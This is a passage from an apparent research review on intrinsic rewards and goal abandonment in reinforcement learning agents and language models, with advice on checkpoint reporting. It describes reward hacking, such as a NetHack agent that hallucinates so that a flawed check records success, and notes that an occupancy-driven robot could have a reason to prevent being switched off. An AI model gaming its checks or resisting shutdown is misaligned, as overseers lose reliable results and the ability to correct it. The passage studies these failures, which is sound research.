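E did better than R on the new task, but the two were not clearly different on the tasks used in the search. Both beat the novelty bonus on all three tasks. The hand-designed reward did best on the new task, where it had the advantage of counting only key pick-ups and the opening of the locked door. E rewarded the first door of any kind, so an agent may have used up that reward before it got to the locked door. Metoyer didn't test this explanation.

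Metoyer then trained new agents with E on DoorKey-8x8 and gave half of them a free reset. The agents with the reset had an average success rate over training of 0.14, compared with 0.83 for those without it, and solved 4 of 20 runs instead of all 20. Agents with no intrinsic reward had done better than the agents with the reset, with a success rate of 0.29 and 8 solved runs, though in a separate set of runs. The agents with the reset collected 0.637 of intrinsic reward per episode, close to the ceiling of 0.640, while those without it collected 0.592. The reset therefore added 0.045 of intrinsic reward per episode, but most of the agents that had it missed a task reward worth nearly 1.

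This result is consistent with the optimal-reward view, which defines the best reward for a given set of environments. No environment in the search had a reset, so the search could not reject rewards that fail when there is one. Metoyer recommends that the search include any exploits designers can anticipate. The experiment doesn't show whether such a search would find a reward that still helps agents learn when a reset is available.

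### An agent that hallucinated its goal

Two rewards can also go wrong together in a way that leaves the extrinsic reward intact. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained agents to play *NetHack*, a game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. They showed pairs of the game's text messages, such as "The door opens.", to the language model Llama 2 and asked which was the better sign of progress. A second network learned a score from these choices, and this score became the agent's intrinsic reward. The agent trained on

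r = α₁ r_int + α₂ r_ext

where α₁ and α₂ are the weights of the two rewards.

Agents trained on the intrinsic reward alone got a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. As a safeguard, Klissarov and colleagues divided the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times that message had appeared in the episode. When they left out this division, the agent got into endless loops, trying to use armor and weapons that its controls didn't let it use.

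The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Success earned an extrinsic reward of 50, and no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. Agents with both intrinsic and extrinsic rewards succeeded about 30% of the time (Dharna and colleagues give 40% in their retelling). But Klissarov and colleagues examined the agents' behavior and found that they almost never left the first level.

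The agent had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed and ate the mold, and the hallucination gave other monsters random appearances. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking, despite the risk of being attacked, until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The software recorded a success because it checked only whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle.

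Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning bad behavior that results from combining rewards that each lead to good behavior on their own. The intrinsic reward made the agent good at fighting and surviving, and the extrinsic reward gave it a reason to use those skills to exploit the flawed check. Agents with only the extrinsic reward didn't discover the trick.

The extrinsic reward was less sound than this description suggests, because it had the same flaw even when agents trained on it alone. Those agents may have been too weak to exploit it. Any other method that produced equally capable agents might also have exposed the flaw. The game's own reward can also cause harm by itself. On the separate task of maximizing the score, agents trained only on the score killed their own pet 99% of the time, because doing so earns points. Agents trained only on the intrinsic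 reward did so 33% of the time.

This was reward hacking but not goal abandonment, because the agent was still earning the extrinsic reward, which Klissarov and colleagues weighted 100 times as heavily as the intrinsic one. A maze robot that did the same thing would make the exit sensor falsely register that it had left. Its success rate would look excellent, whereas the success rate of a robot that circles past the exit would fall. Lowering the intrinsic coefficient would not send the cheating robot to the real exit, since the false sensor reading would still earn the +1.

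A more direct remedy is to correct the check. Klissarov and colleagues tried a version of the task in which success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents with both rewards still found the Oracle in some episodes, though less often than they had appeared to under the original check. On the original task, where the loophole remained, the agent learned to go down into the dungeon and look for the real Oracle after the instructions to Llama 2 were reworded with nearly the same meaning.

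## What if movement or exploration is itself the objective?

Some researchers want their agents to keep moving. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) proposes the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent has no task and tries to make its future as varied as possible. It looks for food and avoids danger only because dying would leave it with no choices to make.

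### The occupancy objective

At each step the agent earns the entropy of its own choice of action. Designers can also reward it for the unpredictability of what happens next. From state s, its expected return is

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( H(A | sₜ) + w H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

The sum runs over all future steps t. H(A | sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's actions in state sₜ, H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of the next state after action aₜ, and w ≥ 0 weights the second term. The formula uses natural logarithms, so nine equally likely moves have an entropy of ln 9, or about 2.2. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that counts rare transitions for more than common ones, changes smoothly, and adds up over the steps of a path.

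Under the best policy, the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it:

V*(s) = ln Σₐ exp( w H(S′ | s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) )

The outer sum covers the actions available in s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′. Because the equation sums over all the actions instead of using only the best one, a state gains value from having many good actions. The best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to its exponential term in the sum, so it strongly favors one action only when the others lead to much worse states.

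In open space with nine moves available everywhere and no randomness, the equation reduces to V = ln 9 + γV, so V is about 220 at γ = 0.99. A dead agent has only one action, staying where it is, so the equation becomes V = γV and V is zero.

Suppose an occupancy agent has nine possible moves, of which one is fatal and the other eight lead to open space. With γ = 0.99, the agent makes the fatal move less than once in 10⁹⁵ tries. A more short-sighted agent, with γ = 0.5, values open space at only 4.4 and makes the fatal move once in 73 tries.

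By the same arithmetic, a hungry agent does better by going to its food. If it has 20 steps to live and spends them moving at random, it collects a total reward of about 40. If it walks straight to food in 10 steps, with no variety on the way, and can move freely from then on, it collects about 199.

This caution depends on how designers set up the end of an episode. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tried measuring entropy relative to a uniform choice among the available actions. By that measure, a dead agent with one action does as well as a live one choosing uniformly among nine, and the simulated agent soon died. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) point out in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* that entropy can be negative when actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, and an agent may then prefer to end the episode early.

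The maze's exit is also a terminal state, so an occupancy-maximizing robot with no reward for exiting would avoid it just as it avoids starvation.

### Four rooms and a cat

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in a grid world of four five-by-five rooms, with food in one corner of each room. The agent could move in eight directions or stay still. It lost one unit of energy per step, gained 10 from food in the main test, and could store up to 100. The researchers calculated the best policy from the known rules, so the results don't depend on whether training succeeded.

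Over 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent spread its time over all four rooms. When it had only five units of energy left, it headed for food with little or no variation. A second agent earned reward for staying alive and a tiny extra reward for food. It spent most of its time near one food source, even though 45% of its actions were random. With that much randomness, it still survived as long as the occupancy agent. An agent that always moved at random starved before it had seen much of the arena.

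The researchers then made one room noisy, so that any move there led to a random neighboring square. Agents with a larger w, which rewards unpredictable outcomes, spent more time in that room. Agents with a higher discount factor spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably reach food from it.

In a second simulation, the agent was a mouse that shared an arena with a cat. The mouse had a home that the cat couldn't enter, but the only food was outside. A wall stood in the middle of the arena. The cat tended to move towards the mouse, and the mouse often drew it into a chase around the wall, which left the food unguarded. When the mouse's energy was high, it ran from the cat, and when its energy was low, it risked capture to eat.

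The occupancy mouse circled the wall about equally often in each direction. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits. It too made some random moves, enough to match the occupancy mouse's average lifetime.

The objective rewards varied actions, so the variety in these results is unsurprising. The purposeful behavior is more interesting, because neither occupancy agent was rewarded for eating or escaping. Such behavior also limits what an observer can conclude about an agent's objective, since a mouse that runs straight to its food looks as if it wants the food, and only its behavior after the meal shows otherwise.

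### Having options or using them

Empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next, also makes death unattractive, since a dead agent has no influence. But an agent can have high empowerment just by being somewhere that offers many options, even if it never uses them. An occupancy agent has to vary its actions to get reward.

In the four-room world, an agent that always moved to the neighboring state with the highest empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. In another test, each agent controlled a cart with a pole hinged on top. The empowerment agent kept the pole nearly upright, where small pushes have large effects, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side. Belikov notes that an agent can score well on empowerment by staying in a small area with many states to switch between.

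*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared the occupancy and empowerment objectives in a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. The agents had to be in a corner to see whether it had food. The occupancy agent traveled between the two corners about 13 times per thousand steps. The empowerment agent went to one corner and explored only the area around it.

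Part of this difference comes from how far ahead the agents looked. The empowerment agent planned five steps ahead, but the corners are eight moves apart, so from one corner it couldn't consider the other. With five actions, planning ten steps ahead would mean considering nearly ten million sequences instead of 3,125, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote judged that this would take too much computation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an empowerment agent with a longer horizon would also stay put.

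Occupancy agents can get stuck as well. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) describes a roulette wheel with a vast number of possible bets. A gambler who wants only to maximize occupancy would play it forever. Similarly, a robot could satisfy an occupancy objective by standing at a large control panel and pressing buttons at random.

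### Can a goal be more than a temporary means?

Moreno-Bote and colleagues distinguish three levels of motivation. An *objective* is the single, permanent principle behind everything the agent does, such as occupying as many paths as possible. A *drive* is a temporary need that serves the objective, such as thirst. A *goal* is a plan with an end point that satisfies a drive, such as walking to one of two nearby wells. The drive and the goal disappear once the agent has drunk, but the objective remains.

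If movement or exploration is itself the objective, rewarding states become a means to go on living and exploring, as Alex Kiefer puts it in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025). This reverses the usual account, in which exploration is a means to reward.

For a pure occupancy agent, then, a goal can only be a temporary means. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues varied how much energy the agent in the four-room world could store. The agent ate often when the store was small but ignored food most of the time when the store was large, because eating was a goal only while it needed to eat.

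Moreno-Bote and colleagues use a dishwashing robot to argue that task rewards are arbitrary and inflexible. Its engineer has to decide how much a clean glass is worth compared with a heavy pot, and those weights may be wrong once the robot moves to a student canteen. But an occupancy robot has no reason to wash dishes. Its owner could let it recharge only after washing a full load, so that it had to wash dishes to stay active. The robot would then wash only as many loads as it needed for power, so with a bigger battery it would leave more dishes dirty.

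A designer can make a goal permanent by rewarding it directly. The agent then values two things for their own sake, which doesn't fit a hierarchy with only one objective at the top. It could also neglect one for the other.

### Three designs

An agent with no task, like one trained on curiosity alone, has no designed goal to abandon. The well-fed mouse that ignores its food is doing what its designers intended, and so is an occupancy robot that never leaves the maze.

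The second design adds a task to an occupancy objective. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues did this by giving the agent in the four-room world a reward of 1 for being at a food source. The agent concentrated on eating when the weight on entropy was small, but ate much less when the weight was large. Only the weight had changed, and the agent could have eaten more, so the intrinsic reward explains why it neglected the task. It didn't neglect the task completely, because it still had to eat to stay alive.

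An intrinsic reward for movement can interfere more with a task that ends the episode. A robot with four available moves at every step earns β ln 4 per step by moving at random, where β is the intrinsic coefficient. With γ = 0.99 and an exit reward of 1, staying and exiting are worth the same when the bonus is 0.01 per step. Random movement earns more than that once β is above roughly 0.007.

*Goal-Directed Empowerment*, by Catenacci Volpi and Polani, combines a task with empowerment differently. The agent maximizes empowerment using only ways of acting that keep its expected task return above a threshold. It may still never finish the task, because the expected return is calculated as if the agent will pursue the task after its next few actions. If there is no penalty for delay, a maze robot could stay within reach of the exit, meet the threshold at every step, and never leave. With a penalty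 for each step, a strict enough threshold would rule out such detours.

In the third design, designers start with a task and add a bonus for varied movement. The formula can be identical to the second design's, but these designers want variety only as an aid to learning, so any task reward the agent gives up for it is a loss.

Yu and colleagues studied this design with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common training algorithm that adds action entropy to the task reward. In their simplest task, the agent started at the left end of a row of five positions and lost 0.05 per step until it reached the right end, where the episode finished. An agent acting at random earned about 0.14 per step from entropy, a net gain of 0.09, so it did better by never finishing.

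With a fixed entropy weight, agents made almost no progress over nine runs. When the algorithm could lower the weight during training, agents eventually succeeded every time, but learned more slowly than agents without an entropy reward. When reaching the goal no longer ended the episode, the entropy reward did no harm, because the agent could keep collecting it there.

The fixed-weight agents had a clear incentive to abandon the task, but they had never learned to do it. The same problem arises with a simulated two-legged robot that Yu and colleagues trained to walk to a distant point. After about a million training steps, the robot began doing the splits and staying in that position until time ran out. By two million steps, the entropy reward had become very small, but the robot was still on the ground.

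The robot lost 100 points for falling over, which gave it another reason to stay down. But robots trained without the entropy reward, or with its running average subtracted, faced the same penalty and soon gave up similar behavior, so the entropy reward probably caused the delay. Yu and colleagues don't report that the robot could already walk to its destination, so this is weak evidence that it abandoned its designed goal.

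### Robots whose goals nobody can list in advance

The definition of goal abandonment is harder to apply to a robot built for open-ended learning, whose general task is to learn as much as it can. Such a robot may invent its own goals and practice skills its designers never considered. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) calls the resulting difficulty the *autonomy-alignment problem*.

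*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that teaching the robot human values, so that it chooses acceptable goals by itself, can never work perfectly. People disagree about which values to include and who should choose them, values change, and a robot may not be able to learn them in all their complexity. Even a closely aligned robot could learn something unacceptable.

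They propose asking instead whether the risk that remains after all precautions is acceptable. Their comparison is a playground, where children will sometimes fall however careful the builders are. The remaining risk is acceptable if it meets three conditions:

- It is limited. This depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, who is exposed, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small risks add up.
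- It is justified. People must be able to defend the decision to accept it, including who bears the risk and who had a say.
- Its assessment is open to revision. Playground equipment that was once safe can burn children in a hotter climate.

Van Lier and colleagues propose introducing robots in stages. Developers would first test what a robot can do, and experts would then decide where it may work. Organizations such as museums or hospitals would try it under supervision and eliminate unwanted behavior before anyone used it at home. The proposal is untested, and they leave open who would oversee it. They also set aside robots that override their assigned objectives, which they consider a remote possibility.

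A household robot that prefers exploring to its chores is therefore a useful test of the proposal. Suppose it can wash up but often wanders around the house instead. If this leaves dirty plates in the sink, the harm is frequent but small and easy to put right, so the risk is limited. If the chore is bringing someone their medicine, the same preference could be dangerous even if the robot rarely acts on it.

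Whether exploration justifies neglecting a task depends partly on what the exploration is for. An owner might accept some missed chores from a robot that is learning the layout of a new home. The same lapses would be harder to defend if the robot had nothing useful left to learn, or if a smaller exploration bonus would have prevented them. It also matters whether the person who chose the robot is the one who depends on it.

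The assessment can be revised only if someone notices the missed chores and is able to change the robot. Setting the bonus to zero without retraining the robot may not be enough. An occupancy objective could also give the robot a reason to prevent being switched off, if it can foresee this and stop it. This would happen if its software treats being switched off as a terminal state, because that state would have zero value for the robot, just as starvation does for the mouse.

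## How can the choice of checkpoint hide or reveal an abandoned goal?

A training run can leave hundreds of checkpoints, and a paper may report the score of only one. The table gives an invented illustration of how much can depend on which one. A single agent trains on the sum of its two rewards, with an intrinsic coefficient β of 1, and its designers save five checkpoints:

| Checkpoint (invented numbers) | Task return | Intrinsic return | Combined return |
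|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 1.70 |

Checkpoint 3 has the best task return. Checkpoint 5 has the best combined return and is also the last.

### Three ways to pick a checkpoint

Checkpoint 3's score of 0.85 shows that the agent learned the task, which designers need to know if they plan to stop training there and use that copy. But someone who sees only that score can't tell that further training ruined the agent. They might copy the method, train for longer and end up with an agent like checkpoint 5.

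The combined return measures how well training did what the designers set it up to do. It rises at every checkpoint, so a plot of it looks like steady progress, although the task return falls by almost 90% after checkpoint 3. Which checkpoint has the best combined return also depends on β. It is checkpoint 3 when β is below 0.5, checkpoint 4 when β is between 0.5 and 0.625, and checkpoint 5 when β is higher. Designers who reweighted the same logged returns could therefore report a different checkpoint, even though the agents' behavior was the same.

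Reporting the score from the last checkpoint rules out picking a lucky one, and it shows where training leads. But the agent's last score, 0.10, is lower than its score at checkpoint 1. Without the earlier scores, a reader would think the agent never learned the task, when it had learned it and then abandoned it.

Some researchers average over all of training, which gives a task return of 0.49 here. Metoyer did this with success rates in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. An agent that learns the task halfway through training and keeps doing it perfectly would score 0.5, and so would one that does it perfectly for the first half and then quits. Metoyer also counted the runs with at least 90% success at the end, which separates those two agents but doesn't separate the one that quits from one that never learned the task.

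### Why the best score is too high

Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50% at each of ten checkpoints, and its designers test each checkpoint on 20 episodes. By chance, some scores will be above 50% and some below. The highest of the ten scores will average about 67%. With 100 checkpoints, the highest score will average about 77%. Testing on more episodes reduces this overestimate. With ten checkpoints and 200 episodes each, the highest score will average about 55%.

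The same effect can make a steady agent look as if it has abandoned its goal. Its best score averages 67% and its last score averages 50%, so it appears to have lost 17 percentage points even though nothing has changed.

A strict threshold reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. *SUN* (2026), which describes a system for training robots, counts a run as collapsed only if its latest success rate is at least 50% below its earlier peak. This rule would still flag about 9% of steady agents as collapsed if designers applied it to the ten tests of 20 episodes.

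Requiring two bad tests in a row also helps distinguish a collapse from noise. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested robot policies on 30 episodes per task, which leaves a margin of error of about 17 points. It counted a task as collapsed when the score fell below half of a reference level. When one low score was enough, one of the three runs with the paper's own method had a collapsed task. When two low scores in a row were required, none of those three runs did, but all six runs with the two other methods still had at least one.

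Designers can correct an inflated best score by retesting the chosen checkpoint on episodes that were not used to choose it. In the ten-checkpoint example, this second score would average 50%. To look for abandonment, they should also test the last checkpoint on the same episodes. If two checkpoints both succeed half the time and each is tested on 200 episodes, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so chance would rarely produce a gap of 20.

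Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, give a real example, though without intrinsic rewards. They trained two agents to land a spacecraft in the game LunarLander. One learned inside a model of the game built from recordings of human play, and the other learned in the game itself. For each agent, they picked the best of 20 checkpoints on 100 episodes, then tested it on 100 new ones:

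| Agent | Score on the episodes used to choose | Score on new episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained inside the model | 217.5 | 189.5 |
| Trained in the game | 193.0 | 183.7 |

The choice of checkpoint had inflated the scores by 28 and 9 points. Correcting for this shrank the gap between the agents from 24 points to 6, which could easily be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the agent trained inside the model was better, but the revised version reports that the two are equal.

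Metoyer had a similar problem when choosing among reward functions instead of checkpoints. The reward with the best search score, 0.707, scored only 0.587 with new random seeds. Scores fell for all three finalists from the CMA-ES search but rose for all three from the random search. Selection bias can't explain the rise, but one set of seeds may have been easier than another. Metoyer also used these second scores to choose one reward from each search, so the chosen rewards' second scores could also have been lucky. The final test used a third set of seeds. On the two tasks used in the search, the chosen random-search reward fell from 0.63 to 0.58, while the chosen CMA-ES reward stayed at about 0.59.

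### Robots that gained and lost skills

An agent's skills can also appear and disappear during training for reasons other than chance. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm and a simulated humanoid on curiosity alone for 100,000 episodes each.

The arm first pushed its two cubes around their bin and up the sloping walls. After about 15,000 episodes it began to handle the red cube more than the other and to lift it, and by 25,000 it could lift it without using the slopes. At around 40,000 it was carrying cubes out of the work area, farther but lower than before. Later it balanced cubes on their edges, and after 80,000 episodes it started to move both at once.

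The humanoid learned to balance in about 2,000 episodes and then to stumble forwards and backwards. By about 40,000 episodes, it could stand on one foot and catch itself when it fell backwards, which led it to sit down. It returned to walking around 55,000 and to balancing after 70,000. A skill missing from one checkpoint may therefore come back later.

In a shorter account of the work, Groth and colleagues explain why the skills disappeared. As the arm repeatedly lifts the cube, the result becomes easier to predict and the curiosity reward shrinks. Training then favors a new behavior that earns more reward, and this behavior overwrites the old one in the same network.

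These robots had no designed goal to abandon, but a designer who wanted the arm to lift cubes could have underestimated what it had learned if they looked only at a checkpoint from the phase when it carried cubes low and far. Groth and colleagues avoided this by saving the arm's policy every 100 episodes and testing each copy 20 times on reaching and lifting. With 1,000 copies, the best single score would be weak evidence, because it would average about 85% even if every copy had a true success rate of 50%. The lifting result is much stronger evidence because the arm kept lifting from about episode 20,000 to 35,000, across 150 consecutive copies.

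Groth and colleagues then taught a new agent to lift the red cube by letting it draw on the behavior of five old, frozen copies. They picked the copies at random from one of three periods: the first 10,000 episodes, the next 10,000, or the 10,000 after that. Copies from the two later periods made learning much faster, helping about as much as hand-designed rewards for reaching and moving the cube. Copies from the middle period led to the fastest learning, although the arm had lifted most steadily after that period.

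The researchers picked the copies at random within each period, so no lucky test score influenced the result. The experiment also gives designers a reason to keep old checkpoints after an agent stops doing its task, since those checkpoints may preserve a skill the current network has lost.

An average over many goals can hide the loss of one. In *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) trained agents to reach goals that the software selected, without any reward from the designers' task. In one environment, a car had to build up speed to climb either of two hills. Its average success over a range of goals slowly rose, but its success on individual goals swung widely. It sometimes reached the top of the harder hill but did not learn to do so consistently. The car's movements involved no randomness, so Åström and colleagues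 suspect forgetting or some other instability in training. Designers who picked a checkpoint by its average success could easily get one that had lost the goal they cared about.

### A bonus that helped early and hurt later

Choosing when to compare two bonuses is also a choice of checkpoint. In *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, such as collecting iron or making a stone pickaxe. Every ten steps, a language model suggested five goals. The agent planned in a learned model of the game and earned a bonus when its imagined actions matched one of the goals. An RND network measured how familiar each goal was, and the bonus for a goal shrank as it became more familiar.

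To find out whether the shrinking mattered, Liu and colleagues stopped training the RND network, so that each goal's bonus stayed constant. Over five runs, agents with the constant bonus did slightly better than agents with the shrinking bonus early in training and much worse later. Someone who compared the two bonuses only early in training would therefore have chosen the one that did worse by the end.

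Doubling the bonus was catastrophic for performance, while halving it reduced performance only slightly. Performance also dropped sharply when the agent could earn the bonus for the same goal several times in one imagined sequence. These results fit the idea that a bonus that never shrinks can keep outweighing the task.

It is still unclear whether these agents abandoned anything. Liu and colleagues argue that a constant bonus keeps an agent repeating simple tasks, so it explores less and is less likely to learn new skills. An agent like that never learns the harder achievements, so it cannot give them up. To tell whether an agent gave up an achievement or never learned it, we would need its success on each achievement over time. Freezing the RND network stopped the bonus from fading, but it also would have given some goals a larger bonus than others throughout, because an untrained network's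 errors differ arbitrarily from goal to goal.

Few studies seem to directly compare the best and last checkpoints of agents trained with an intrinsic reward. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues mapped behavior at only two points in training, and *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds a rise and then a fall in language models. For game-playing agents, Metoyer's logs for *Satisfied, Not Solving* come closest to such a comparison. Metoyer could time both a rise in use of the reset and a fall in success for only seven of the 80 DoorKey agents with a reset, and in all seven the rise came first. Abandonment would produce that order, but seven agents are too few to support a firm conclusion.

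The logs also have to be detailed enough to show when a habit formed. Metoyer wanted to know whether agents that kept picking up the key had started doing so before they first reached the goal, but the logs were too coarse to tell for 21 of 30 such agents.

### How to tell abandonment from incapacity

An agent with a low task return late in training may never have learned the task, may have learned it and then forgotten it, or may still be able to do it but collect the bonus instead. Four tests help tell these cases apart, and all work better if the designers also have an early checkpoint that succeeded at the task.

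Logging the task return and the intrinsic return separately helps distinguish abandonment from other failures. If the task return rises and then falls while the intrinsic return climbs, as in the invented table, abandonment is a plausible explanation. If both fall, training has probably damaged the agent more generally. If the task return never rises, the agent has not learned the task.

A fall in task return doesn't by itself show that an intrinsic reward made an agent abandon its goal, because agents without one get worse too. Smolyanskiy and Shock also tested a controller that planned its moves with their learned model of LunarLander. In five of eight runs with identical code, its score rose and then collapsed. One random seed led to a collapse on one type of graphics card but not on another. The model's predictions on recorded play kept improving, so a designer who watched only those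 would have missed the collapse. Designers therefore need to compare several runs with the intrinsic reward to several without it.

The size of the intrinsic return may also reveal little. Metoyer's failing agents earned 0.71 to 0.74 per episode in undiscounted homeostatic reward, while agents without the reset earned 0.56 to 0.74 in the settings where they all solved the task. The ranges overlap because this total depends only on the agent's needs at the start and end of the episode. The actions that earn the reward can be more informative. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) breaks down the curiosity reward by action in a MiniGrid task with a row of rooms. Agents trained with ICM earned a larger share of this reward by turning on the spot than agents with a modified bonus did, and they moved forward less. The difference grew with the number of rooms.

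Starting the agent beside the goal can help distinguish abandonment from trouble finding the way. If the maze robot fails from its usual start but takes the exit when placed next to it, it probably has trouble finding the way. A robot that prefers a constant bonus should refuse the exit even from there, because the break-even bonus doesn't depend on distance. If the robot refuses an exit that its earlier checkpoint took from the same cell, abandonment becomes more likely, though it could also have forgotten the last move.

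The new starting point can also distort the result. The robot may rarely have seen the exit from that angle. If the bonus resets every episode, a robot placed there will also find all the nearby corridors novel, whereas one that had walked there would already have collected some of their bonuses. Designers should therefore try several starting cells and directions, and run the early checkpoint from each.

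How the test picks actions matters just as much. Smolyanskiy and Shock trained a policy to imitate successful human landings. It scored 186 when the test sampled each action from the policy's probabilities, and −190 when the test always took the most probable action. The human pilots had fired the main engine in short bursts, and always taking the most probable action turned these into continuous firing. If a designer tested an early checkpoint by sampling and a late one by taking the most probable action, a stable agent could seem to have lost its skill.

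Counting time-outs helps distinguish an agent that collects a bonus until the end from one that falls into pits, because only the first will often run out of time. Recording when each episode ends and where the agent is then also helps. Many exits on the last steps suggest that the agent knows the way and is delaying. Time-outs close to the exit are more suspicious than time-outs in a distant corner.

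But an agent with no bonus can run out of time too. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, agents without a bonus on one task learned to avoid falling, but then used up all 128 steps of every episode without reaching the goal. Agents with a bonus fell more often and succeeded. The time-outs came from too little exploration, so a designer who mistook time-outs like these for abandonment and removed a bonus would have made things worse.

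Long episodes also inflate other counts. Metoyer at first labeled an agent as exploiting a loop if it repeated a rewarded action more than five times per episode. This twice mislabeled agents that had never learned the task, because an agent acting almost at random for 640 steps will pick things up and put them down many times. Counting actions per step avoids the problem.

The most informative test is to continue training without the bonus, because this removes the suspected cause. The designers make two copies of the late checkpoint and train both for the same number of steps, one with the bonus and one with β set to zero. They also train a new agent on the task reward alone, to see how quickly the task can be learned from scratch.

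| Copy with the bonus | Copy without the bonus | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still fails | Recovers much faster than the new agent learns | The agent could still do the task, and the bonus kept it from doing so |
| Still fails | Recovers no faster than the new agent learns | The agent had lost the skill or never had it |
| Recovers | Recovers | The decline was temporary, perhaps because the bonus was fading |
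| Still fails | Still fails | Removing the bonus is not enough |

If recovery is slow but an early checkpoint did well, the bonus may still have caused the agent to lose the skill. Training for the bonus could have overwritten it, as happened with Groth and colleagues' arm. Only a comparison with agents that never had the bonus would show whether the bonus caused the loss.

If neither copy recovers, the agent may be circling so reliably that it never reaches the exit by chance. It then gets no reward from which to relearn the task, even with the bonus gone. Starting some training episodes near the exit would help check this. The agent's estimates of future reward may also still include the old bonus and need time to adjust.

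The two copies should differ only in the bonus. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a run resumed from a saved checkpoint with a stronger entropy bonus. The run restored both the network and the state of the optimizer, the part of the training software that sets the size of each change to the network. This is good practice because resetting the optimizer can affect performance. When Smolyanskiy and Shock reset it in two healthy runs, one got moderately worse. But the *Long-MDR* run also lowered the learning rate, so it can't isolate the effect of the bonus.

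### When is it fair to choose the best checkpoint?

Choosing the best checkpoint is legitimate when the designers will use that copy and stop training it. If the maze robot leaves the maze reliably at checkpoint 3, they have no reason to install checkpoint 5. They should choose by task return, since that measures what they want, and they should do so before the final test. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), which involves no curiosity bonus, is a good example. It compared an untrained starting point and five later checkpoints on a development set, chose the one from step 100, and only then ran the final test on separate data. It reported all the checkpoints in its analysis of how training went.

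The same choice is misleading as evidence about a training method. The best checkpoint, once retested, is enough to support a claim that a bonus helps agents learn a task, but a claim that they keep doing it requires the later checkpoints too. This matters most for an agent that will keep learning after deployment. If its designers start it from checkpoint 3 with the same rewards, it may well end up behaving like checkpoint 5.

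Methods being compared should also have the same number of checkpoints to choose from, because a method with 100 has more chances of a lucky score than one with ten. Testing checkpoints also uses experience. Smolyanskiy and Shock report that their agent trained inside the model needed about 65 times less data from the real game than the other agent, but they say this excludes the episodes used to compare checkpoints. Testing 20 checkpoints on 100 episodes each takes 2,000 episodes. At about 300 steps per episode, that is 600,000 steps, over three times the 180,916 steps of human play that the method needed. This testing is quick in a simulator, but on a physical robot it could take longer than the training.

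A paper that reports a chosen checkpoint should therefore disclose:

- the rule for choosing, and whether the researchers fixed it before seeing the scores;
- the number of checkpoints and runs they chose from, and the number of test episodes for each;
- the chosen checkpoint's score on new episodes;
- the last checkpoint's score on the same episodes;
- the task return and the intrinsic return throughout training, for each run separately.

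The separate curves matter because an average over runs can hide abandonment. Suppose ten agents each learn the task and later give it up, but at different times. Some are succeeding while others have stopped, so the average can stay near 50% for much of training, just as it would if every agent succeeded about half the time.

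## Do language models trained on internal rewards drift from their task?

Language models can also lose accuracy while their reward rises. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics problems. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the training software rewards those whose final answer matches the known correct answer.

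Since 2025, several teams have tried to train language models without correct answers. They reward something calculated from the model's own output, such as its confidence. Accuracy usually rises at first, but in many of these experiments it then falls while the reward keeps rising.

These models train on the internal reward alone. Their developers want correct answers and measure accuracy on separate test problems, but the training reward doesn't depend on accuracy.

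### Rewards from the model's own output

At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a reward called self-certainty, which measures how far these probabilities are from being equal. At one position it is

C = (1/V) Σ ln( 1/(V pⱼ) )

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and pⱼ is the probability of token j. The reward is the average of C over the whole solution. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give 0, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.43, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08.

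An entropy reward is the negative entropy of the same probabilities, so it also favors confidence. The three examples earn −1.39, −0.94 and −0.17. The entropy bonuses for maze robots have the opposite effect because they reward variety.

Another option is to reward the probability of the whole solution, which is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a solution of 10 tokens earns 0.35 and one of 100 tokens earns 0.00003, so this reward strongly favors short solutions.

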